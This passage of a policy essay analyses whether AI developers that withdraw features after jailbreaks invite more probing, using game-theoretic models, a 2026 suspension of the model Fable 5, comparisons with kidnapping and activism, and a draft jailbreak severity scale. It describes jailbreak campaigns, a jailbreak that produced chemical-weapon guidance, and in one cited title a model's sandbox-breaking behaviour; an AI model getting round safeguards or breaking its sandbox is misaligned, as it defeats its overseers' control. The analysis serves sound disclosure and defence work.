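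Some users complained in July that Fable 5 had become worse, citing restricted coding and blocked questions about basic biology, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Fable’s Return and Fallout*. The biology complaints probably had a different cause, since Anthropic had knowingly launched the model with broad biology filters. By November, Fable 5.2 was blocking 55% fewer requests in early tests, and Anthropic described its safeguards as equally strong (Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). Microsoft loosened Bing's limits in a similar way, but Anthropic began with a complete shutdown it hadn't chosen.

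Anthropic also promised the government closer access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security. Officials will be able to test these models and their safeguards before release, alongside Anthropic's staff. The company will also tell them quickly about significant jailbreaks. It has begun drafting a common severity scale with other firms and taking reports through a new programme on HackerOne.

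### When somebody else can force the retreat

An outside authority adds a second route to r, the chance that a failure leads to a withdrawal. Let d be the chance that the developer withdraws the feature by itself, and f the chance that a government forces a withdrawal if the developer doesn't. Then

r = d + (1 − d)f

A developer can reduce d to zero by never retreating, but r then still equals f. The table shows r for a developer that retreats after three in ten failures and for one that never retreats. The campaigner in the earlier example probes when r is above 0.4.

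| Developer's own chance of retreat (d) | No outside authority (f = 0) | f = 0.2 | f = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.65 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

A developer's firmness affects whether the campaigner probes it only in the middle column. The campaigner probes neither developer when there is no outside authority, and both when there is an eager authority.

Firmness might also raise f. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access, "this would have never happened". The source had an interest in blaming Anthropic, but the claim is believable, because officials who think a threat is urgent are more likely to act against a company that dismisses it. Suppose a developer that refuses to change anything faces a forced withdrawal half the time, while one that quickly narrows the feature faces it one time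 in ten. If neither ever withdraws a feature voluntarily, r is 0.5 for the first and 0.1 for the second, so the campaigner attacks the first. In the chain-store models, refusing to retreat can only discourage such people, because no outside authority can force the firm to retreat.

Probers should have learned very little about Anthropic's character from the suspension. A strong developer and a weak one would both obey a legal order, so by Bayes' rule obedience does not change the developer's reputation. If anything, Anthropic's refusal on Friday morning made it look stronger. Probers could, however, learn about the government's readiness to act.

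### Who could gain from a suspension

The findings from Amazon's researchers went privately to a few officials, so persuading those officials mattered more than the public reaction, and the researchers did not need a viral failure. That can make it easier to benefit from probing. If officials will act on a narrow jailbreak, a prober who wants a suspension can skip the many hours of expert work that a universal jailbreak may take. 0DIN, a company that pays researchers for jailbreaks, said it already had eleven jailbreaks that worked on Fable 5.

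This weakens one reason for thinking that rivals rarely probe each other. In the earlier example, each of five competitors gained 4 from a withdrawal, too little to justify probing with a one-in-five chance of success. With a 0.9 chance, the expected gain is 3.6r, which exceeds the cost of 1 once r is above 0.28. The gain is realistic, since CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* warns that overly strict controls encourage buyers to switch suppliers. The suspension lasted only nineteen days, but nobody knew on 12 June how long it would last.

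But a rival would have to consider the risk to its own model. If helping to get Fable 5 suspended raised the chance of a similar order against the rival's model by 20 percentage points, and that order would lose the rival 20, the expected loss of 4 would cancel the gain. The danger was real in June, when OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was on hold while the company held daily technical talks with the government.

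Officials also don't treat all reports alike. According to Rozenshtein, Sacks stressed that the warning came from a "highly credible trusted partner". An anonymous user with the same screenshot would have had little reason to expect a response. So f is high for a few well-connected organisations and close to zero for most hobbyists. Those organisations have more to lose than hobbyists if officials later decide they exaggerated.

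None of this is evidence about why Amazon acted. It had invested in Anthropic and offered Claude models through its cloud business, so a suspension was likely to hurt it too. Kahn reported that it was unclear why Amazon had tested Fable 5's safeguards or when it first contacted Anthropic. Amazon said only that governments often seek its advice on potential security risks. A sincerely alarmed company would have made the same calls as one that wanted the model withdrawn, and the researchers' work fits the definition of good-faith testing if they wanted the problem fixed. Amazon later helped Anthropic review the findings and joined the work on the severity scale. Treating every such report as sabotage would discourage honest reports, which a government needs most.

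### July to December 2026

As of early December, no other developer appears to have received a similar export-control order. The nearest parallel is GPT-5.6, which OpenAI released widely in July after a preview that the government had required. That review came before launch and did not follow a public failure. Axios reported in June that OpenAI had complained that such reviews were not sustainable.

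Observers disagreed about what to expect next. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist who works on AI, told Axios that the order "could turn out to be a one-off" (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026). R Street, a think tank that favours light regulation, pointed out that the president's executive order on AI, signed ten days before Lutnick's letter, had explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing for frontier models. Under that policy, f should have been close to zero, but Lutnick's letter showed that it wasn't. Kessler told the House committee in July that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they ignored the voluntary process in the executive order. A prober who believed Kessler would put f higher for a developer that had skipped the government's tests than for one that had passed them. Pre-release testing may also lower f because officials who already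 know a model's narrow jailbreaks are less likely to panic when somebody reports one.

Few attempts to jailbreak Fable 5 itself are on record. Within days of the launch, a researcher publicly claimed to have done so. Kovacs, an editor at the trade site SecurityWeek, reported that Anthropic examined the examples and concluded that Fable 5 had not produced some of them and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. The researcher's claim came before the suspension, so the suspension can't have caused it. While the model was offline, 0DIN promised that its researchers would be there "to check the lock again" when Fable 5 returned. The suspension had clearly given 0DIN something to advertise, but testing every new model is the company's normal business, and it gave no sign of wanting another shutdown.

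Nobody appears to have published counts of jailbreak attempts on Fable 5 from before and after the suspension. Even a clear rise in reports from July would be hard to interpret, because Anthropic had just opened a new channel and invited people to use it. A shift in where people send their findings, from developers to government officials, would be a better sign of the incentive. Outsiders would have trouble seeing that shift, since Amazon, for one, says it does not share details of its discussions with governments.

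## Evidence from kidnapping, protest, international crises and laboratory games

Researchers have the kind of counts for kidnappings, protests and disputes involving governments that they lack for AI probing. Like someone probing an AI system, a kidnapper choosing a victim or an activist choosing a company to boycott has to guess whether the target will concede. The results vary a good deal, partly because some challengers want the concession far more than others.

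### Ransoms and later kidnappings

Since 1973 the US government has publicly refused to pay ransom or free prisoners in exchange for hostages, and officials defend this policy mainly as a deterrent. Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, tested this idea on kidnappings from 1978 to 2013. They compared the United States and Britain, which both publicly say they won't pay, with the rest of the European Union and with ten countries whose governments reportedly do pay, including France, Germany and Italy. They used a statistical model to look for dates when the rate of kidnappings changed and to estimate how much kidnappers' earlier successes in negotiation raised it.

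Between 2001 and 2013, such successes led to 64% to 87% more kidnappings, depending on the group of countries. Over the whole period, the increase was 26% to 57%. The countries' behaviour differed less than their public positions did. Jenkins (2018) reports in *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?* that after 2001 kidnappers won concessions in 10.7% of cases involving Americans and 23.8% of those involving citizens of the ten paying countries.

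Jenkins has studied hostage-taking since the early 1970s, mostly at the research organisation RAND, and doubts that the policy deters anyone. He used a terrorism database that lists 356 kidnappings of Americans between 1970 and 2016. There were 78 in the 1970s, 66 in the 1980s and 118 in the 1990s, so the numbers did not clearly fall after the government announced its policy. Americans were also the most frequent victims, followed by the British, whose government also refuses to pay. *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?*, a study by the think tank New America of Western hostages taken since 2001, also found no clear link between a country's policy and how many of its citizens were kidnapped.

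But totals like these don't show each person's risk. New America counted 225 American hostages and 143 French ones. If four times as many Americans as French people were within kidnappers' reach, a French person's risk would have been about two and a half times an American's. Jenkins acknowledges this problem and accepts that kidnappers might have taken more Americans if the US government had paid ransoms.

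Brandt and colleagues partly avoid it by following each group of countries over time. The main weakness of this approach is that much else changed over the same years. Al-Qaeda's kidnappers, for example, moved into former French North Africa, where Europeans were easier to find than Americans. Most of the ten paying countries also belong to the European Union, so similar results for those two groups are not independent confirmations.

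The histories of individual countries give some support to both sides. In September 1969 Brazilian guerrillas kidnapped the US ambassador, and Brazil freed 15 prisoners to get him back. The following year it freed 40 for the German ambassador and agreed to a deal for the Swiss ambassador under which it eventually freed 70. Jenkins thinks Brazil's evident willingness to deal invited these later kidnappings. Uruguay refused such deals, yet guerrillas there kept kidnapping people, often for publicity and sometimes without demanding anything.

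Jenkins concludes that the evidence that concessions encourage kidnapping is stronger than the evidence that refusing them deters it, though he admits he is "on soft ground". A mixture of motives could explain this pattern. Refusing concessions removes the reward for kidnappers who want money or the release of prisoners, but those who want publicity still get it. Similarly, a hobbyist who breaks a chatbot keeps the screenshot even if the developer doesn't withdraw the feature. Jenkins thinks that catching kidnappers and breaking up their organisations reduces kidnapping more than any policy on ransoms.

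Refusing kidnappers' demands can also lead them to choose other targets. When Argentina's government took a hard line, guerrillas began to seize company executives, and their demands grew from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. An AI developer that refuses to pull features might similarly divert campaigners to a competitor that gives in. This would help the developer, but the total amount of hostile probing might not fall.

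Ransoms also fund further kidnappings. Uruguay's guerrillas needed about 30 bank robberies to raise a million dollars, while Argentina's could raise it with one kidnapping. Some of the increase that Brandt and colleagues found may therefore have occurred because kidnappers had more money, not because they had become more hopeful. A group with more money might seize more people of every nationality, which would also explain why Jenkins and New America found no clear link with national policy.

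### Companies that give in to activists

McDonnell, King and Soule (2015), in *A Dynamic Process Model of Private Politics*, studied whether pressure from activists makes a company more receptive to later demands. It seems natural to expect causation in the other direction too, with activists targeting companies that have given in before. The study followed 300 large American companies from 1993 to 2009 and measured receptiveness by how each company handled shareholder proposals on social issues.

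A company can accept such a proposal, in which case the activists withdraw it, or let shareholders vote on it. It can also ask the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, for permission to exclude it. McDonnell and colleagues counted these responses as positive, neutral and negative. If P is the number of positive responses, N the number of negative ones and V the number of proposals, a company with more positive than negative responses scores

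(P² − PN) / V²

The score is (PN − N²)/V² when a company gives more negative than positive responses, and zero when the numbers are equal. A company that receives five proposals, accepts three, fights one and lets one go to a vote scores (9 − 3)/25 = 0.24. Scores range from −1, for a company that fights every proposal, to 1, for one that accepts them all.

Pressure seemed to change companies. Each extra boycott or proposal raised the odds that a company would publish its first social responsibility report the next year by about 16%, and the odds that it would create a board committee on social responsibility by about 26%. The first estimate is rather uncertain because it is less than twice its standard error. McDonnell and colleagues also compared 121 cases in which a company took one of these steps with 121 similar companies that took neither. The scores of the companies that acted rose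 by 0.23 relative to the others, and a difference of about that size remained four years later.

Most of that gap came from the comparison companies, whose scores fell by about 0.15, while the companies that had acted became more receptive by about 0.08. McDonnell and colleagues matched companies on things they could measure, such as size, earlier challenges and press coverage, but a new chief executive who wanted better relations with activists could have caused both the report and the friendlier responses.

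The study also includes a simple comparison that is more directly relevant to retreat. The table shows the average number of challenges per company per year, grouped by the company's most recent response.

| Company's recent response | Social proposals | Boycotts |
|---|---|---|
| Resistant (score below 0) | 1.46 | 0.22 |
| Neutral (score of 0) | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Receptive (score above 0) | 0.63 | 0.08 |

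Activists challenged receptive companies about twice as often as neutral ones, as the claim that retreat invites attacks predicts. But they challenged resistant companies more than twice as often as receptive ones. Resistant companies were also larger and got more press coverage, so activists may have chosen them for those reasons. The companies may also have become resistant because they faced so many demands. In a footnote, McDonnell and colleagues raise the possibility that companies attracted more proposals by becoming receptive and then began to resist them.

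*Taking Aim*, a later paper by the same researchers (McDonnell, Soule and King, 2017), gives a reason to expect activists to target both the most receptive and the most resistant companies. Activists can easily win concessions from receptive companies, while resistant ones provoke anger that helps a campaign recruit. The researchers tested this idea with 15 years of data on 300 large companies. If it is right, a developer could attract campaigners either by conceding too readily or by making a show of never conceding. A developer that handled failures quietly and did neither would attract the fewest.

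Activists often target companies even when they have little chance of winning. In the 2015 study, 22.4% of the 210 boycotts ended in a concession, and only four of 1,181 proposals at the 250 largest companies won a majority of shareholder votes between 2006 and 2014. Companies can still make concessions when a proposal fails, but many activists evidently value the publicity too. In 2010, the animal rights group PETA held shares in more than 80 companies so that it could submit proposals to them.

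King and McDonnell (2015), in *Good Firms, Good Targets*, found that companies that cultivated a socially responsible image were more likely to face boycotts. They argue that bad behaviour is more noticeable in a company that claims to be good, and that attacking a well-regarded company brings activists more attention. If an AI developer advertises its caution, its product failures may therefore make better stories for probers, whether or not it then withdraws anything.

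### Governments that back down

Scholars of disputes between countries disagree mainly about whether observers learn anything from a retreat. The political scientist Daryl Press studied decisions by Nazi leaders in the 1930s and by American policymakers during the Cold War. He found no evidence that either group predicted an opponent's behaviour from its record of backing down. In his view, leaders consider whether the opponent is strong enough to carry out a threat and cares enough about the issue to do so.

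Applied to AI, Press's argument would mean that withdrawing a minor feature is weak evidence of how a developer will treat its main product. A campaigner would do better to ask how much money the product makes and whether large customers depend on it. The Slashdot reader who guessed that Google had little to lose by removing Gemma reasoned this way.

Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo, in *Revisiting Reputation* (2015), reply that a country's record matters because observers learn from it what the country cares about. By the time a crisis starts, leaders have already taken that record into account and are discussing new information such as troop movements, so a historian who reads only documents from the crisis will find few references to earlier retreats. It is better to look at which countries get challenged in the first place.

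They did this with a list of 2,332 military disputes and threats between countries from 1816 to 2001. For each pair of countries in each year, they recorded whether one started a dispute with the other. A country got a bad reputation if it yielded without using force, and a good one if it used force and won. The reputation had full weight in the following year and declined to zero over ten years.

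Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo found that a country that had yielded the year before was more than two and a half times as likely to face a challenge as one that had not yielded for ten years. Some countries get into more disputes, which gives them more chances both to yield and to be challenged. After allowing for this, yielding still more than doubled the risk. Winning had a smaller effect. A country with no recent victory was 50% more likely to face a challenge than one that had won the year before.

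Yielding also raised the risk of challenges from countries that had taken no part in the earlier dispute. When Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo left out the country that had won the concession, the increase in risk after yielding dropped from over 100% to about 60%. A change of leader made no clear difference. A country that had just yielded over territory was more than fifteen times as likely to face a new territorial challenge, while yielding over other issues had a much smaller and less certain effect on that risk.

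These effects are large, but the countries that yielded weren't chosen at random. Unrest at home, for example, might make a government both more likely to yield in one dispute and more likely to face another. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo controlled for military and economic strength, distance, alliances and permanent differences between pairs of countries, but their data might not capture a temporary weakness that neighbours could see.

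Their own example also shows how a reputation can mislead. Before Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, its foreign minister reasoned that Britain had preferred a deal to a fight over colonial issues since the Suez crisis of 1956, and expected it to do so again. Britain's record helped to bring on the invasion, as Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo say, but Britain responded by sending a fleet. A developer could similarly face more probing because of past retreats even if it had decided never to retreat again.

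The academic dispute has narrowed since. In *When the world's at stake*, a reply to the two researchers in War on the Rocks, a critic agreed that a state's record probably influences its adversaries, but rejected the idea that the United States must intervene in one country to be able to coerce another. *Redefining the Debate Over Reputation and Credibility in International Security*, a review of newer books, describes them as a step towards consensus that reputation matters, with more attention to when it does.

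### Governments facing several separatist groups

A government that faces demands for self-rule from several ethnic groups is in nearly the same position as the chain store, since each group can watch how it treats the others. Walter (2006), in *Building Reputation*, examined separatist movements between 1956 and 2002. Governments that refused to accommodate one group were significantly less likely to face a second or third challenge. Governments were also less willing to accommodate a group when the country had many others and the land those groups might claim was valuable, so they seem to have considered later challengers.

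But governments don't choose at random when to refuse, and a government strong enough to refuse one group may deter the others by its strength alone. Bormann and Savun, in *Reputation, Concessions, and Territorial Civil War*, also cite several later researchers who found no sign that one group's success encourages others, and suggest that the effect depends on how the first group won its concession and who is watching.

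They tested this on 723 ethnic groups in 120 countries between 1946 and 2013. Grants of self-rule after fighting made rebellion by other groups more likely, but grants without fighting had no such effect. Almost all the increase came from groups that had neither self-rule nor a share in government. For these groups, seeing another group win self-rule by fighting raised the chance of a new rebellion by more than 2.5 percentage points in the first year, and the effect faded to almost nothing within ten years.

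The difference between the two kinds of concession is somewhat uncertain, because Bormann and Savun could tell their effects apart only with a one-sided test, which is easier to pass than the usual two-sided test. But it makes sense that if a government gives way only to rebels, other groups learn that they have to rebel. Bormann and Savun quote a rebel leader from north-east India who said in 1989 that the government would "negotiate only with those groups that show their force".

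An AI developer that fixes or withdraws a feature after a private report makes the equivalent of a concession without fighting, and teaches people to send such reports. Google's handling of its health summaries seems to have taught people not to report problems privately.

### Reputation games in the laboratory

Experimenters can remove many of these uncertainties by deciding what everybody earns and knows. Camerer and Weigelt (1988), in *Experimental Tests of a Sequential Equilibrium Reputation Model*, had students play a lending game with the same structure as Kreps and Wilson's model. One borrower met eight lenders in turn, and each lender could see how the borrower had treated the earlier ones. A lender earned 10 by refusing a loan, 40 if the borrower repaid it and −100 if the borrower defaulted. An ordinary borrower earned 60 by repaying and 150 by defaulting. In some sessions the borrower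 had a one-in-three chance of being an honest type, who earned more by repaying than by defaulting.

A lender who makes a loan is like a prober who stays away, because both trust the long-lived player to do what its reputation promises. Lending is worthwhile if the chance of repayment is above 110/140, or about 0.79. This figure replaces b in the earlier formula, so with n lenders left, a lender should lend if the borrower's reputation for honesty is above 0.79 to the power n. That threshold is 0.38 with four lenders left and 0.30 with five, so a reputation of one third is enough while at least five remain. The first four lenders should always lend. An ordinary borrower should always repay the first three, then start to default some of the time.

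With practice, the students came fairly close to this. Lenders were generous early on and more careful later, and ordinary borrowers protected their reputations until near the end. The exact frequencies didn't match, but Camerer and Weigelt could explain much of the difference by assuming that lenders expected about 17% of ordinary borrowers to behave honestly anyway. That assumption raises the starting reputation from 0.33 to about 0.45, enough for a fifth lender to lend without hesitation. Similarly, probers may think a developer is more stubborn than it has given them reason to expect, which would benefit a weak developer.

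In *On the Existence of Predatory Pricing*, Jung, Kagel and Levin (1994) tested the chain-store story with students playing either established firms or possible challengers. Weak firms often fought early challengers to look strong, as the theory predicts, and were more likely to share the market near the end. Again, players needed experience to behave this way, and their choices matched the theory's general pattern better than its exact probabilities. In *Reputation and Civil War*, Walter combined experiments on undergraduates with data on separatist movements and concluded that reputation strongly influences behaviour.

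These experiments are good evidence that people can build a reputation and respond to somebody else's. They are much weaker evidence of how often this happens outside the laboratory. The experimenters tied every challenger's pay to the response and gave them all an accurate record of earlier responses. Students could play the same game dozens of times in an afternoon, while a campaigner may see only a few comparable withdrawals in a year.

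### How well the findings transfer to AI

The table compares each setting with AI probing on the points that matter most for whether a concession encourages further attempts.

| Setting | Challengers | Cost of an attempt | Is a concession the aim? | Do they see earlier outcomes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI probing | Very many, often anonymous | Seconds to hours of effort | Mainly for campaigners and some politicians | Withdrawals, but few quiet repairs |
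| Kidnapping | Fairly few groups, some unidentified | Risk of prison or death | Often, along with publicity | Partly, since governments may hide deals |
| Corporate protest | Many organisations, mostly named | Low for a proposal, higher for a boycott | Often, along with publicity | Usually |
| Disputes between countries | Governments that know each other | Risk of war | Usually | Usually |
| Separatist conflicts | A few groups in each country | Risk of war | Yes | Yes |
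| Laboratory games | A handful of paid players | A small sum of money | Yes, by design | Always |

In most of these settings, challengers want the concession more consistently than AI probers do, so the measured effects are probably too large for AI probers as a whole. If campaigners account for 10 of every 100 hostile sessions and a retreat doubles their sessions, the total rises only to 110. Yielding raised the risk of a new dispute between countries by about that much, roughly doubling it. The increase in probing could still matter a lot to the developer, because campaigners look for the failures most likely to force a withdrawal.

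However, a prober who can make a convincing fake with one sentence needs much less encouragement than a government, which needs a good reason to expect success because it may lose a war if it misjudges its neighbour. Anonymous probers are also harder to stop than kidnappers. Breaking up a kidnapping gang stops its members from trying again, but a prober whose anonymous account is banned can still do so.

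The findings on corporate protest transfer best, because activists are the closest match to the mix of hobbyists, journalists and campaigners who might probe an AI system. Activists can study companies before choosing a target, and many benefit from a campaign even when the company refuses. An attempt can also be cheap. A shareholder proposal required only $2,000 of stock, held for a year. The companies that resisted most openly faced the most challenges, which should worry a developer that expects a tough reputation to deter probing. However, the comparison between resistant and receptive companies is among the weakest evidence here about cause, so it does not show that resistance itself attracts probers.

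The research on countries and separatists has better tests of whether a concession encourages the next challenge, but its settings are much further from AI. The importance of similarity seems most likely to carry over. A developer that withdraws an image tool over fake disasters should probably expect campaigners to try fake disasters on its next image tool, and should worry less about its coding assistant. The finding about excluded groups also fits, because campaigners who already got what they wanted have little reason to attack again.

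Of this evidence, the figure of 64% to 87% more kidnappings applies least well to AI features, although it is the easiest to quote in an argument against withdrawing them. A ransom gives kidnappers money for weapons, vehicles and hiding places, so it can increase kidnapping even if nobody's expectations change. A campaigner who gets an AI feature withdrawn gains nothing that makes the next feature easier to break.

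## Response rules fixed in advance

A campaigner who gets one feature withdrawn can better estimate r, the chance that the next failure will lead to a withdrawal. A developer can provide that information by publishing a response rule before anything goes wrong. The campaigner then learns less from each withdrawal, if the developer keeps to the rule when a failure goes viral.

### Why a developer might tie its own hands

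The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a bargainer can gain by giving up choices. If a buyer can prove they can't pay more than a certain price, the seller has to accept that price or lose the sale. A buyer who could pay more will face pressure to do so.

Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott, in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), showed that a government can get a bad result by doing what is best at each moment. In one of their examples, a government would prefer that nobody lived on a flood plain, so it says it won't pay for flood defences. But once people have built houses there, protecting them is the better choice, so the government builds a dam. People foresee this and build the houses, though they would have stayed away if they had believed the government would never build the dam.

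A developer with a mild viral failure is in much the same position. Suppose it would lose 3 from bad press if it kept the feature and 2 from reduced use if it withdrew the feature. Once the failure is public, it withdraws the feature. But the campaigners targeted the developer because they foresaw that decision. If they had expected the developer to keep the feature, they would not have targeted it, and the developer would have lost nothing.

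A published rule against withdrawing features over mild failures solves this only if the developer's penalty for breaking it is greater than 1, the difference between the two losses. Embarrassment might be enough, because reporters can compare the promise with what the developer did. A private resolution by the board would not work, since probers put little trust in a commitment they can't see.

The rule also has to commit the developer to act on serious failures. Few people would believe a promise to leave a dangerous feature running, and nobody should want the developer to keep that promise.

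### What a rule has to settle

The trigger for pulling a feature should depend on what a failure lets people do and whom it could hurt. Views and headlines are a less reliable basis, though easy to count, because campaigners can drive them up and a dangerous fault reported privately won't produce any.

"Any successful jailbreak" would be just as bad a trigger. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes a June 2026 proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can stop every hostile prompt. A developer that withdrew its model after every jailbreak could never keep one running for long, and r would be 1.

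A rule also needs a range of responses, each with a deadline. For an image tool like the one in Google Earth, the rule might look like this.

| Failure | Response | Deadline after the first report |
|---|---|---|
| A rude or absurd picture | None | None |
| A realistic fake of a disaster or military site | Block the subject | Two days |
| Such fakes still get through after the block | Switch the tool off | One day |
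| Fakes are deceiving people in a real emergency | Switch the tool off | Two hours |

The deadline for responding has to run from when a problem is reported. If it ran from the first article about the problem, a private warning could go unaddressed for months, as the British health charities' warnings to Google seem to have.

CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) proposes a similar ladder for the US government's response to jailbreaks of powerful models. The steps run from patching the flaw, through broader repairs to the safeguards and limiting access to identity-verified users, to cutting off public access. CNAS wants officials to choose a step based on a severity assessment, but does not specify which results should lead to which step.

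The conditions for bringing a feature back should be specific enough for outsiders to check. Suppose independent testers must first make 300 varied attempts to reproduce the old failure. If none succeeds, the success rate is probably below 1%, because a 1% rate would produce at least one success 95% of the time. That estimate applies to later probing only if the testers' attempts resemble what later probers will try, so the testers should include some who want to embarrass the developer.

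A feature can also come back in stages. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models a lab that commits to a release schedule for a model that both attackers and defenders can use. To protect people from a software flaw, a defender has to find it, write, test and ship a patch, and wait for users to install it. An attacker only has to find the flaw and build an exploit, or work backwards from the patch once it ships. If both get the model on the same day, the attacker's shorter route remains an advantage, so the defender does better with a head start.

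The result depends on estimates from language models and concerns first releases. But giving defenders access before the public also makes sense for a relaunch. The Commerce Department did this, whether or not officials intended to, when it let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again before Fable 5 returned to the public.

Someone has to apply the rule, preferably not the executive embarrassed by the bad press. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the safety frameworks of leading AI companies have "weak teeth" and sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear decision authority. Landolt and colleagues point out that these frameworks mainly govern whether to deploy a model. A company can therefore have a detailed framework and still have no rule for what to do when screenshots of a failure start to spread.

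Finally, testers need to know where to send a report. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with concrete routes for reporting jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from any programmes they run for reporting security flaws. SpaceXAI offers an email address for model problems. Barton-Cooper used it in October 2025 to report a jailbreak that had produced step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, and got an automated reply.

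### Anthropic's draft severity scale

The most detailed public attempt at a harm-based trigger came out of the Fable 5 suspension. In early July 2026 Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it is developing with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below.

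A reviewer scores a jailbreak on four axes and adds up the results.

| Axis | What it measures | What earns a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Output that greatly speeds up the work of experts |
| Breadth | How many targets or kinds of attack it works on | One technique that works on many tasks |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort and skill with AI models an attack still takes | Success on the first or second try |
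| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could get hold of the technique | A technique that is already public |

Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, gives examples from both ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is rated CJS-4, while help with a simple database attack that common tutorials explain is rated CJS-0.

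Capability gain matters most, because if it is zero, scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0, however easy or widely known the jailbreak is. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw that month, when no other tool could, would have been severe. The same jailbreak today would have zero capability gain, because every scanner already detects the flaw.

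Comparing a jailbreak with existing tools helps ensure that the trigger depends on harm. The comparison would also have affected the argument in June, because Anthropic said several weaker models could find the weaknesses that Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to find. A reviewer who accepted this would probably have scored the capability gain at or near zero, and a score of zero would have made the finding CJS-0.

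However, officials also worried about what else people could extract the same way. The stop at zero handles this badly because if the only demonstration of a new technique involves a harmless task, the capability gain is zero and the reviewer never scores breadth, which is meant to show whether the technique would also work on dangerous tasks. It would be safer to try the technique on a standard set of harder requests before scoring it.

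The moving baseline creates another difficulty. If one company releases a powerful model with weak safeguards, attackers have a new tool, and the same jailbreak of any other company's model is rated less severe. That rating is correct as a measure of extra harm, but it would make a careful developer's obligations depend partly on its least careful competitor.

Once a reviewer has added up the scores, Anthropic can raise the resulting level but cannot lower it. It might raise the level if, for instance, the flaw will take a long time to fix or is worse in combination with other known flaws. This rule stops the company from explaining away a bad score. It also means that public pressure can only raise the level, so a campaigner with a mild jailbreak still has a reason to seek publicity.

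### What Anthropic has promised to do

A scale describes how bad a jailbreak is, but a response policy also has to assign an action to each level. Anthropic said when it announced Fable 5's return that it would use the scale to "calibrate our response", and it made one specific commitment. For the most severe class, such as a jailbreak being used to devastate power grids or banks, it will begin deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirms the severity. It is also setting up a team to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock.

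That announcement did not say at what level Anthropic would withdraw a model, how long it might take to confirm the severity, or what would have to happen before a withdrawn model returned. A prober therefore can't work out r from it. A preliminary mitigation might be a stricter classifier, which would be narrowing, or a shutdown.

In November, Ferreira (2026) reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had proposed its own rating system. It grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These are close to three of Anthropic's axes, so the system may be the draft's successor. OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of common software flaws, is also developing a broader score for weaknesses in AI systems.

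CNAS's proposal includes an axis that Anthropic's lacks, which is whether a jailbreak keeps working for only a single exchange, through a longer conversation or through a long task that the model carries out by itself. This axis seems worth adding, since a real cyberattack takes many steps.

All these schemes borrow from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. Resilient Cyber warns that CVSS worked well as a shared way to describe severity but badly as a trigger for action. For years US agencies based their repair deadlines on the scores, which don't show whether anybody is exploiting a flaw or whether the affected machine is reachable from the internet. The US cybersecurity agency has since replaced those mandates with a decision procedure that takes such facts into account. Similarly, a jailbreak that is trivial in a shop's chatbot could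 be disastrous in an agent with access to the shop's servers. A response rule should therefore combine the score with what the product can do.

### Three policies compared

The earlier example of the campaigner illustrates the value of a rule. One session in five finds a failure, each session costs 1, and the campaigner values a failure at 1 and a withdrawal at 10, so a session is worthwhile only if r exceeds 0.4. Suppose 5% of the failures found are serious.

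| Policy | r | Campaigner's expected gain per session | Serious faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always retreat | 1 | 0.2 × 11 − 1 = 1.2 | Removed |
| Never retreat | 0 | 0.2 × 1 − 1 = −0.8 | Left running |
| Retreat only for serious failures | 0.05 | 0.2 × 1.5 − 1 = −0.7 | Removed |

A developer that always retreats attracts the campaigner and withdraws 95 features over mild failures for every five it withdraws for good reason. Never retreating keeps the campaigner away but leaves dangerous features in public use. Under the third policy, the campaigner stays away and the developer still withdraws the dangerous features. None of the three policies has much effect on the hobbyist, who values the failure itself at 8 and probes anyway.

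The third row assumes that the campaigner takes whatever failures come up. A campaigner who has read the rule will look only for serious ones, because each of those is certain to bring a withdrawal and so is worth 11. If z is the chance that a session aimed at serious failures finds one, the campaigner goes ahead when

11z > 1

or when z is above about 9%. An ordinary session finds a serious failure only 0.2 × 0.05 = 1% of the time, so aiming has to be at least nine times as effective.

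The value of z depends on the product. Van Ess asked the Google Earth tool for four alarming fakes and got all of them, so z was close to 1 and no rule of this kind would have kept campaigners away. z also varies among the most capable models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that one of them helped to find tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple public techniques, so z was probably much higher for those two than for the others.

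The developer can make a serious failure less valuable to the campaigner by narrowing the feature instead of pulling it, whenever narrowing removes the danger. If the campaigner values narrowing at 3, as in an earlier example, a serious failure is worth 4 instead of 11. The campaigner then needs to find one in more than a quarter of sessions for probing to be worthwhile.

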